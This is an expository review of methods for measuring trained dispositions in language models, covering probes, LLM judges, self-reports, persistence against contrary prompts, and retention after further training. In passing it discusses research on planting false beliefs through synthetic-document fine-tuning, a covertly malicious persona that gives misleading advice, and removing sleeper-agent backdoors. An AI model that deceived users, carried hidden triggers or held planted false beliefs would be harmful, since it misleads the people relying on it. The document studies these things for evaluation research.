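Reporting the share of answers cut off by the length limit lets readers judge how much the limit could have affected the results. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies that share by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete answers. On one set of prompts, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit in 48.5% of trials, and these passed 45 percentage points less often, so the limit may have lowered its overall pass rate by up to 22 points. The actual effect could be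 smaller because hard prompts tend to produce long answers that would have failed anyway.

### A probe that failed on fresh prompts

After training failed, Sadasivan tried to change the model's behaviour while it ran, without changing its weights. Sadasivan looked for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention mechanism, whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect answers, then scaled down their contribution. Five attempts on two models produced no clean success. In some, the disposition did not change or changed in the wrong direction, and in others the content of the answers got worse. The only promising result disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the attempt with a different random seed.

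One analysis of the heads seemed to find a very large difference between correct and incorrect answers, more than 1.3 standard deviations. Sadasivan dismisses this result because the two groups' average activations pointed in almost the same direction. That reason alone isn't conclusive, since a small gap between the averages can matter if the activations vary even less around them. A stronger objection is that the analysis used the same answers to choose the direction of greatest difference and to measure that difference, which exaggerates it.

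The last experiment used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Gemma 4 E2B sounded confident in 53 of 58 correct answers about cooking and in 38 of 42 incorrect ones, so its tone gave almost no information about whether it was right. Sadasivan hoped a probe could predict correctness from the activations at the last token, so that the system could add a hedge to doubtful answers.

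The usual score for such a probe is the AUC (area under the curve). It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan first used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. This gave an AUC of 0.683 on 100 prompts. On 193 new prompts written by a different model, the AUC was 0.516.

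Sampling error is about ±0.10 for the first figure and ±0.09 for the second, by a standard approximation. The cross-validation result was therefore clearly better than guessing, and the fall is larger than chance would normally produce. Cross-validation can mislead because the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. If questions about sauces happen to be easier in that collection, a probe can score well by recognising that a question is about sauces.

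The fresh prompts also seem to have been harder. Gemma answered 58% of the original prompts correctly but only 28.5% of the fresh ones, although Sadasivan describes both sets as coming from the same distribution. The probe may have failed partly because of this shift in difficulty, but a developer could not have relied on it either way.

Sadasivan turned these checks into a five-step procedure:

1. Cross-validate the probe on the original prompts. The AUC should reach 0.65, but Sadasivan does not count this as evidence. The cooking probe scored 0.683.
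2. Test it on fresh prompts from an independent source, with the same scoring rubric. The AUC should reach 0.63. It was 0.516.
3. Train separate probes for every disposition under study. All four failed, with AUCs between 0.439 and 0.518 on fresh prompts.
4. Average the activations over several layers, in case the information is not in the last one. The AUC was 0.557.
5. Repeat the test on a model from a different family. On SmolLM2-1.7B the AUC was 0.519.

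Fresh prompts are the most valuable part of this procedure, and the later steps are weaker than they look. Sadasivan takes AUCs below 0.5 in step 3 as a sign that the probes were detecting the wrong property, but with 193 prompts, values around 0.44 are within sampling error of 0.5. In step 5, SmolLM2 answered only 9 of the 193 fresh prompts correctly, which makes the sampling error about ±0.19, so this test could easily have missed a useful probe.

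The procedure also would not have caught the two original mistakes, the 512-token output limit and the biased judge. Sadasivan suggests that a properly separate test set would have caught them, but the limit would also cut off answers to new coding problems, and the judge would still be biased. Catching these mistakes requires checking the output limit and the judge.

The study is also limited by having one author, only small models, and tasks that cover only coding and French cooking. All the probes were linear, so a more complex classifier might have found something they missed. Only Gemma 4 E2B went through all three approaches (training, head intervention and probing), so the claim of consistent failure across five models relies on models that did not all get the same tests. Sadasivan also did not try reinforcement learning that rewards successful outcomes, such as code that passes its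 tests. The results are good evidence that imitating a disposition's style can fail in small models, but weak evidence about larger models or other training methods.

### Checking the judge

A judge should not know which model wrote an answer or which result the researcher expects. Evidence on how much this knowledge distorts scores is mixed. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examined prompts that stated whether two records really described the same thing. The judges' scores correlated well with those of human annotators on non-matching pairs (0.78 to 0.87) but poorly on matching pairs (0.23 to 0.41). The judges may have anchored on the label, but the human scores on matching pairs also varied little, which by itself lowers a correlation. Blinding is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

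Hiding the model's name from the judge isn't enough if the model's style gives it away, as hedging phrases could have done in Sadasivan's first test. Giving the judge a narrower task helps. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice about realistic dilemmas. Their judge only decided which of two prewritten actions the advice matched, rather than rating the advice for empathy or impulsiveness. It agreed with the researchers' labels in all 100 cases they checked, though if those cases were chosen at random, its true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

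A judge model can also give different verdicts when it compares the same answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning reversed a quarter of the majority verdicts tested, though this test covered only ten questions. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. These rates are probably near the worst case, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and both judges were small, older models. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the inconsistency may come from position rather than chance.

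Repeating a measurement does not remove a consistent bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs (reliability 0.992). But when it saw every pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would favour each equally. Researchers can detect this bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict follows the answer or the position.

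Comparing a judge with people requires more than the percentage of matching verdicts, since two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 79–85% with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers, but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and kappa presumably includes them, so trouble with ties may account for much of the rest.

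A judge's performance also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked near the bottom there, though it was fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend validating a judge on at least two kinds of task. For a disposition, the most relevant check is to compare the judge with human labels on a sample of the outputs under study. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used 150 responses, which two people labelled independently. The judge's agreement with the humans could then be measured against the humans' agreement with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

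Ratings of brevity can be checked against an objective measure, word count. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three LLM judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44. People were evidently responding to something besides length, perhaps whether the extra words were useful. An LLM judge's verbosity ratings may therefore reflect little more than word count. It makes more sense to count tokens directly, which is cheaper, and use the judge to check whether the answer is complete.

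Judges don't necessarily prefer long answers. When Norman and colleagues asked judges which of two answers was better, the correlation between length and verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. They tested only one rubric and caution against assuming the same for others.

### Asking the model about itself

Another easy test is to ask a model whether it tends to be brief, cautious or agreeable. Such self-reports often fail to predict behaviour, and they are also subject to the response-scale bias that Meyer and colleagues found.

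*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with personality questionnaires and then with tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty, social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, about what would be expected by chance. Telling a model to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

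These questionnaires were made for people, so the traits they measure may not suit language models. Contreras tested this with 300 new items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The resulting scores were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap when models gave advice. The models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option.

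Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They replaced broad personality items with questions about one specific behaviour, such as how the model intended to play a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 across three of the four tasks, which is similar to the correlation in people. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to about zero. Overall, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive relationship.

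A self-report that stays in the conversation becomes part of the prompt and can influence what the model does next. A researcher might then mistake this influence for a disposition. Asking for the self-report in a separate conversation avoids this, but even then it can at most supplement a measurement of behaviour.

Personality prompts can change behaviour as well as self-description. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts for low conscientiousness lowered some models' scores on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. But these prompts told the model to respond to each task as someone "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", so the models may have scored lower because they were following instructions. Neither this result nor the weaker effect that Han and colleagues found provides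 much evidence about what training has stored in the weights.

### Sampling error and multiple comparisons

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample of the possible prompts and outputs, and a confidence interval indicates how much a result might change with another sample. If we treat HumanEval's problems as a random sample and the two models' results as independent, Sadasivan's original 15.3-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 points. The corrected 8.0-point loss has an interval from an 18-point loss to a 2-point gain, so it is not statistically significant. The original gain was significant even though it was false, because confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for a bad output limit. Comparing the models problem by problem might narrow the second interval, but on these figures alone, we can't conclude that the training helped or hurt performance.

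More outputs do not always mean much more evidence. Suppose a researcher measures how much training shortens answers, using $P$ prompts and $k$ outputs for each. If the true effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and individual outputs vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Pk}}.$$

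Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points between prompts ($\sigma_p$) and 40 between outputs for the same prompt ($\sigma_s$). With 1,000 outputs in total, the standard error is 4.4 points for 50 prompts with 20 outputs each, and 1.8 points for 500 prompts with 2 outputs each. Repeated sampling helps show how a model tends to respond to one prompt, but adding prompts is a more effective way to reduce uncertainty about how it responds in general.

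Results can also vary with wording. Contreras asked about the same tendencies directly and through short scenarios, and the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats test items, judges and small changes to the input as separate sources of error in a judged evaluation. A study of brevity could treat wording the same way, by writing each request in several ways and reporting how much the shortening varies between them. If it varies a lot, a narrow confidence interval from one wording understates the uncertainty.

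Researchers who test many traits, tasks or models are also likely to find some apparent effects by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one result below the usual 5% significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, with behaviour in 88 combinations of model, task and trait. Three correlations were significant at that threshold, fewer than the four or five expected by chance, and only one was in the expected direction. If the researchers had reported only that one, it could have looked like evidence of a personality trait.

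Holm's correction makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Contreras applied it to 25 correlations between the new questionnaire and the Big Five. The largest correlation was 0.53. With 25 models, that gives a p-value of about 0.006, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the corrected threshold for the smallest of 25 p-values is 0.002, so none of the correlations counted as significant.

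The correction works only if researchers also count the comparisons they tried and dropped, such as those using different random seeds, penalty weights or judge prompts. Contreras registered the study's plan before collecting data and listed every later departure from it, which lets readers see how many chances there were to find an effect.

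## Does the disposition hold against contrary instructions?

Trained dispositions usually hold against contrary instructions, at least in part. In an experiment with four small models and 18 tasks, training still shifted choices in its original direction about four times in five when the prompt asked for the opposite. Behaviour that came only from a system prompt was much easier to override. But some of the trained models' apparent resistance may arise because training can also make a model worse at following instructions of any kind. Distinguishing a robust disposition from this general decline requires an extra control, which the main experiments on personality include only partly or not at all.

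### Two models, two prompts

A test of resistance needs results from the starting model and the trained model, each with and without an instruction that opposes the trained behaviour. The table gives invented figures for a model trained to be brief, showing the percentage of answers shorter than 100 tokens.

| | No instruction | Instruction to explain in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 5% |
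| Trained model | 70% | 35% |
| Effect of training | 30 points | 30 points |

The effect of training under a contrary instruction is the difference between the trained model and the starting model when both receive the same prompt. Here it is 30 points, the same as without the instruction. Comparing the trained model's 35% with its own earlier 70% wrongly suggests that the instruction halved the disposition, and comparing it with the starting model's 40% without the instruction wrongly suggests that the effect of training disappeared or even reversed. Both comparisons ignore that the instruction lengthens the starting model's answers too.

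Let $s_0$ and $t_0$ be the rates for the starting and trained models without the instruction, and $s_1$ and $t_1$ the rates with it. Then

$$(t_1 - s_1) - (t_0 - s_0) = (t_1 - t_0) - (s_1 - s_0).$$

The left side is the change in the effect of training. The right side is how far the instruction moved the trained model, minus how far it moved the starting model. Full persistence therefore means that the instruction moved both models equally, not that the trained model ignored it. If the trained model did ignore the instruction, it would stay at 70% while the starting model fell to 5%, and persistence would be 65/30, or 217%. A figure that far above 100% is a reason to check whether the trained model still follows instructions at all.

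Contrary prompts vary in strength. The mildest contain no instruction, and the model just continues a conversation in which the earlier answers lack the trained behaviour. Testers can push harder by asking for a different style, assigning a character with opposite traits (OpenAI's researchers did this with harmful and helpful personas), telling the model that its training was faulty, or arguing with it over several turns. Any single wording can fail for reasons unrelated to the disposition, so a good test uses several wordings at each strength.

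### Opposing personality prompts

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the full design in *More Than Just Style* (2026), using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used DPO to train two versions of each model, one to prefer answers that stress logic and consistency ("Thinking" in the Myers–Briggs personality scheme) and the other to prefer answers that stress empathy and personal values ("Feeling"). Both versions trained on the same 12,159 pairs of answers, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so each is a good matched control for the other. They then used a short prompt to request one preference or the other, either in line with the training or against it.

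The tasks did not mention personality. The models had to decide what an indirect reply meant, choose between lotteries, buy or sell a stock, and respond to offers in a negotiation. Liu and colleagues call an effect "retained" if the trained model differs from the unprompted starting model in the same direction with and without the opposing prompt. By this rule, the effect was retained in 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%) and reversed in 36.

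That rule involves the second mistake from the invented example. Liu and colleagues also publish all four figures for every comparison, so readers can compare the models under the same prompt instead. Each row below shows a Feeling version under a Thinking prompt. Rates are percentages, and effects are in percentage points.

| Choice and model | Starting | Trained | Starting, opposing prompt | Trained, opposing prompt | Effect without prompt | Effect under prompt | Published verdict |
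|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect reply unclear (Llama 3B) | 23.9 | 72.4 | 3.3 | 33.2 | +48.5 | +29.9 | Retained |
| Picks the machine it knows less about (Llama 3B) | 74.3 | 31.3 | 78.6 | 66.3 | −43.0 | −12.3 | Retained |
| Picks the riskier lottery (Llama 3B) | 54.5 | 69.7 | 22.9 | 24.4 | +15.2 | +1.5 | Reversed |
| Buys the stock (Llama 3B) | 41.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −28.7 | 0.0 | Retained |
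| Breaks off bargaining (Qwen 3B) | 85.2 | 99.7 | 4.3 | 84.1 | +14.5 | +79.8 | Reversed |

The last two verdicts are misleading. With the opposing prompt, neither model ever bought the stock, so training made no difference, yet the rule counts the effect as retained. In the bargaining task, the starting model almost never walked away when given the opposing prompt, while the trained model still walked away 84.1% of the time. The rule counts this as a reversal because 84.1 is slightly below 85.2.

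Comparing the models under the same prompt changes the overall result considerably. Of the 36 "reversed" comparisons, 28 still show an effect of training in its original direction, but in about two dozen of the 102 "retained" ones, training had not changed the choice in the first place. Excluding those, the direction holds in roughly 80% of comparisons. The average effect of training is about 10 points without the opposing prompt and about 9 with it. The published 73.9% therefore understates the evidence for persistence.

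Results varied widely around the average. Effects on interpreting text kept their direction in 41 of 42 comparisons, but effects on individual decisions did so in under two thirds of the comparisons where there was an effect to keep. About half of the failures on decisions came from prompts that took both models to 0% or 100%, which left no room for a difference that a milder prompt might have revealed. Many of the effects are only a few points, especially in the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues trained each version once, used one wording for each personality prompt, and did not test the retention rate for statistical significance. Several of the tasks are also variants of each other, so the 138 comparisons provide less evidence than 138 independent experiments would.

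The limits at 0% and 100% also make the same change in a tendency look small near either end and large in the middle. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretch out the ends of the scale. In percentage points, the opposing prompt made the effect on bargaining more than five times as large, but in log-odds the effect only rose from 4.1 to 4.8. For indirect replies, the effect shrank from 48.5 percentage points to 29.9 but grew from 2.1 to 2.7 in log-odds. The effect on lotteries nearly vanished on both scales. Neither scale is the correct one, so a conclusion that holds on both is safer than one that holds on only one. Log-odds also become very uncertain near the limits (the trained model's 99.7% in the bargaining task means 350 of 351 cases).

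A personality questionnaire would not have detected nearly all of this. The Llama 3B model gave 63.0% Feeling answers before training and 82.6% after it. Under the Thinking prompt, the trained model gave 10.9% and the starting model 8.7%, a difference of one answer out of 46. As in the previous section's self-report experiments, the prompt changed the model's self-reports more than its choices. The questionnaire was no better for testing whether a supporting prompt adds to training, because a Feeling prompt raised both the starting and the trained Llama model to 93.5%, which left little room for a difference.

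### Instructions to drop a persona

Liu and colleagues tested whether trained preferences withstand an opposing prompt, but not whether preferences set by a prompt alone would. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared how well trained and prompted personas hold up. They gave three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and covertly malicious ones. For each persona they wrote a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements describing its character, and trained the models in two stages:

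1. In distillation, a larger model answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then made the larger model's answers more probable relative to the model's own.
2. In introspection, the distilled model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trained on these by supervised fine-tuning.

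One baseline was a system prompt containing the constitution. The other was activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes. Each model answered 500 prompts in its persona, then answered them again with one of eight added instructions to stop playing a role or to write neutrally.

Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier on the ordinary answers to recognise which of the eleven personas had produced each one, then applied it to the answers given under pressure. They report its F1 score. For one persona, let $P$ be the share of answers the classifier assigned to that persona that really belonged to it, and $R$ the share of that persona's answers that it recognised. Then

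$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses evenly among eleven personas scores about 0.09.

System prompts were the least robust method. When told to drop the persona, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Distillation alone held up better on average than prompting or steering, and distillation followed by introspection held up best. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) describes a similar contrast even without contrary instructions. A model prompted to act paranoid kept interrupting itself with disclaimers, while a model trained on paranoid choices did not.

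This test doesn't run the starting model under the same instruction for comparison, but having eleven personas largely makes up for that. All eleven versions of a model went through the same kind of training, so if a classifier can still tell them apart, something specific to the persona has survived. The surviving trait may be weak, though. The classifier has no category for "no persona", so a faint trace of sarcasm in an otherwise neutral answer could be enough for it to pick the right label.

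A bigger difficulty is that the eight instructions don't all ask for the same thing. Some ask for a neutral tone or the manner of a standard assistant, which opposes a sarcastic persona. Others tell the model to stop acting and answer as itself. For a model whose persona comes from a system prompt, that means discarding the prompt. But if training has changed the model's default, a model that answers sarcastically is answering as itself, and so is following the instruction. That would be good evidence that training changed the default, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to show, but not that the persona resists contrary instructions. Separate scores for the two kinds of instruction would be more informative than the average over all eight.

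The second test avoids this difficulty. The original model, before any persona training, wrote the first answer in a conversation. The user then asked for more, and a trained model wrote the second answer. Nothing in the request opposes the persona, so the model doesn't have to disobey to stay in character, but it may drop the persona by imitating the plain first answer. The table gives the classifier's scores on the second answer. It also shows how often, in a separate comparison, an LLM judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of the alternatives.

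| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the second answer, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 on the second answer, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Judged more coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

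Introspection training clearly helped the persona survive an out-of-character start, but it isn't clear whether the introspection itself or the additional training was responsible. The fully trained models received about 8 million tokens on top of the roughly 6 million used for distillation. A matched control would get the same amount of extra training on in-character answers to ordinary questions.

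The coherence results matter because a behaviour can survive contrary instructions but become so exaggerated that the answers no longer make sense, as sometimes happened with steering. Steering applies the same vector to every token whatever the prompt asks, which may explain why it is hard to override and why it can exaggerate the behaviour. Maiya and colleagues had to tune the vector's strength by hand for each model. These results are somewhat uncertain because the judge was the same model that wrote the training answers for distillation, and it may have favoured a style close to its own.

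### Facts that withstand an argument

Slocum and colleagues applied a wider range of pressures, although they implanted false facts rather than behaviour. They judged the depth of a belief by whether the model uses it in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether it survives scrutiny and challenge, and whether the model's activations represent it as they represent true statements, which they checked with probes.

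They expected some false claims to be harder to implant than others, so they chose 24 at four levels of plausibility. The easiest were about events after the end of the model's training data. The next two levels were conceivable claims about earlier events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete that repairs itself by absorbing methane. The hardest contradicted basic science or history, like the inverse cube law of gravity from the first section.

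For each fact, they compared the best of twenty system prompts with two methods that change the weights. AlphaEdit edits particular weights to replace one short statement with another. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook pages, that treat the false fact as true. The target model then trains on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Without the web pages, the model brings up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

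The models first answered an open question about the fact, without any pressure. They then faced three challenges:

- In the self-scrutiny test, a system prompt warned the model that it had learned something false and asked it to rely on common sense and first principles.
- In the critique test, the model had to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact.
- In the debate, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to change the first model's mind.

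Document training did best on all three tests. Self-scrutiny lowered the models' belief in the false fact only slightly, they usually failed to spot it in the critique test, and in the debate they often argued back with supporting details from their training documents. However, even these models often gave up the least plausible facts. Models given the fact only in a system prompt changed their answers much more. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

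Making a model reason more did not consistently reduce its belief in a false fact. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six of the facts. They asked it for more steps, deeper analysis or longer thought, or forced it to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens, up to about 1,200. The model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning, whether that answer was true or false.

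A system prompt leaves the model's earlier knowledge in the weights, so a request to reason from first principles can bring out the old answer. Document training changes the weights and adds background, evidence and consequences along with the claim, so someone who disputes the claim also has to dispute many other things the model has learned. Variety in the documents seems to matter, since models trained on paraphrases of a single description used the fact less in related tasks than models trained on diverse documents.

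When the implanted fact is implausible, the same mechanism works against the training. The model learned much physics during pretraining that depends on the inverse square law, and training on 40,000 documents doesn't replace all of it. A model that reasons about planetary orbits can still find the contradiction. This explanation fits the results, but the facts compared may differ in more than plausibility. Implanting the same claim in models with more or less prior knowledge of the subject would test the explanation directly.

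The scoring may also make the models look slightly more robust than they are. An LLM judge classified answers as matching either the false fact or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. A model that became evasive in the debate could therefore score as well as one that held its position. The researchers discarded many answers about events after the training data ended. On the open questions about these events, the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time, and the starting model about 50%.

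These experiments test beliefs, so their method carries over to dispositions but their results may not. An implanted fact can contradict other things the model knows, and that conflict seems to determine whether the fact survives. A tendency to write short answers isn't true or false, so it can't contradict what the model knows. The model might therefore keep the tendency more easily when argued with, or it might give it up more easily because nothing else in the model depends on it. Slocum and colleagues limit their conclusions to isolated facts and leave values for later work.

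But their tests are easy to adapt. To test brevity, a researcher could ask the model to criticise a short but complete answer and count how often it lists missing detail as a fault. In a debate, a second model could argue for four turns that the answers leave too much out. The researcher would then ask a fresh question and measure the length of the reply. The starting model has to go through the same debate, since any model may write more after repeated complaints about brevity.

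### Resistance or poor instruction-following?

Suppose training on thousands of short answers has damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. It still writes two sentences when told to explain in detail, so a comparison with the original model under that prompt makes its disposition towards brevity look very persistent. But the same model also answers in English when the user asks for French. It ignores the request for detail because it follows instructions badly in general, and brevity is its default.

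The control is to give both the starting model and the trained model instructions that have nothing to do with the trained behaviour. A researcher testing brevity could ask for a formal tone, a certain language, a numbered list or a particular word in the first sentence, and a program could check most of these. Suppose the starting model follows 90% of such instructions, and two trained models ignore a request for detail equally often. If one of them follows 88% of the unrelated instructions, its resistance is specific to brevity, but if the other follows only 50%, much of its apparent resistance is probably a general failure to follow instructions. The unrelated instructions should be about as demanding as the contrary one and appear in the same place in the prompt, because otherwise a model might pass only because they were easier to follow.

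Accuracy on standard benchmarks can't replace a control for instruction-following. Maiya and colleagues tested three of their personas on five benchmarks and found little loss, except in the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages misleading advice. But these benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model can do well on them without following any instructions about how to write. When a persona persists despite a request for a neutral tone, the experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of that is due to poor instruction-following. Maiya and colleagues have released the trained models, with restricted access to the riskier personas, so the instruction-following control would take few resources to run.

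The questionnaire in Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the control, though they didn't design it as one. They gave it to the trained versions of three of the four models with an opposing prompt. The table shows the share of Feeling answers under the Thinking prompt.

| | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Feeling version | 10.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |

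The trained models followed the personality prompt almost as well as the starting models did, so their resistance in the other tasks is unlikely to come from a general failure to follow such prompts. The evidence is incomplete, because a prompt is easier to apply to a question about personality than to a negotiation over the price of a used bicycle.

The fourth model, Llama 8B, is harder to assess because Liu and colleagues did not run this questionnaire with prompts on it. In a task that asks whether a speaker is committed to a claim, its Feeling version replied with a single label, as instructed, in only 77 of 1,009 answers, compared with 580 for the starting model and 819 for the Thinking version. In the same task, the Thinking prompt raised the share of "false" labels from 12.4% to 45.4% in the starting model, but only from 1.2% to 2.9% in the Feeling version. A model that ignored instructions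 would also show such a small change.

On indirect replies, the Thinking prompt lowered the share of "unclear" labels by 25.0 points in the starting model and by 27.4 points in the Feeling version. The Feeling version still labelled 40.9% of replies unclear, compared with 2.9% for the starting model. So the Feeling version doesn't ignore prompts in general, and the effect of its training on indirect replies seems to persist despite the contrary prompt. Its result in the speaker-commitment task remains ambiguous.

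Even specific resistance isn't always what a developer wants. A model trained to avoid harm should keep doing so when a prompt tells it to stop. But a model trained to be brief unless the user asks for detail should give detail when asked, and stay brief when the only pressure is a long-winded conversation so far. Averaging persistence over these last two cases would hide whether training had achieved either behaviour.

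## Does the disposition survive further training?

A trained disposition often partly survives further training, but how much survives depends on what the model learns next. In one experiment, training small models on chemistry weakened values they had learned during pretraining, but they still showed those values more strongly than models that had learned them later or not at all. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply in every model. Adding a few thousand safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the damage. A behaviour that disappears may return later, so one measurement after further training can't establish that it is no longer encoded in the weights.

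### Measuring retention

A researcher gives the trained model and a control the same further training on something else, then measures the behaviour at intervals. A matched control is best, since the starting model has had less training overall and may change at a different rate. Let $m(t)$ be the measured behaviour after $t$ steps of further training, for instance average answer length on fresh prompts. Retention is a version of the first section's persistence, the remaining difference from the control divided by the original difference:

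$$R(t) = \frac{m_{\text{trained}}(t) - m_{\text{control}}(t)}{m_{\text{trained}}(0) - m_{\text{control}}(0)}.$$

A retention of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the two models now behave alike. The lengths below are invented.

| Steps of further training | Control | Trained model | Difference | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 tokens | 240 tokens | 160 | 100% |
| 100 | 420 tokens | 268 tokens | 152 | 95% |
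| 400 | 460 tokens | 348 tokens | 112 | 70% |
| 1,600 | 500 tokens | 452 tokens | 48 | 30% |

After 1,600 steps, the trained model writes longer answers than the control did at the start, yet 30% of the effect remains. Retention also falls if the control moves toward the trained model, for example because the new data consists of short answers. This can happen even if the trained model hasn't changed, so researchers should publish both models' answer lengths as well as the ratio. If the original difference is only a few tokens, sampling error can produce almost any retention figure.

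Retention is measured under one particular course of further training, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, can change the result. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a study of how well training removes hidden behaviours from Llama models, found that tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed by a factor of more than ten. If only the product of rate and steps mattered, the factor would have been three. A claim that a behaviour survived 1,000 steps therefore means little without the learning rate. Comparisons between models are fairer once the models have learned the new task equally well. Researchers also need to check general abilities, because training that ruins a model removes its dispositions too.

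The choice of data matters just as much. Training on chemistry lessons may weaken a tendency toward caution without contradicting it, whereas training on examples of reckless advice directly opposes it. OpenAI's test of its matched pair used harmful examples. No dataset is neutral when the disposition is brevity, because every training answer has a length. A researcher could write short and long versions of the same chemistry answers and report how much of the brevity remains after training on each. If the model stays brief only after training on the short answers, that is little evidence of robustness, because those answers themselves encourage brevity.

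### Values and refusals after chemistry training

Developers usually add a model's values at the end of training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether values learned from the start are more robust. They pretrained five 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For about 10% of the documents, another model had written a short first-person reflection judging the content by a written constitution. One model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third received both treatments. The other two were trained without reflections, and for one of them the researchers filtered out harmful documents. All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety.

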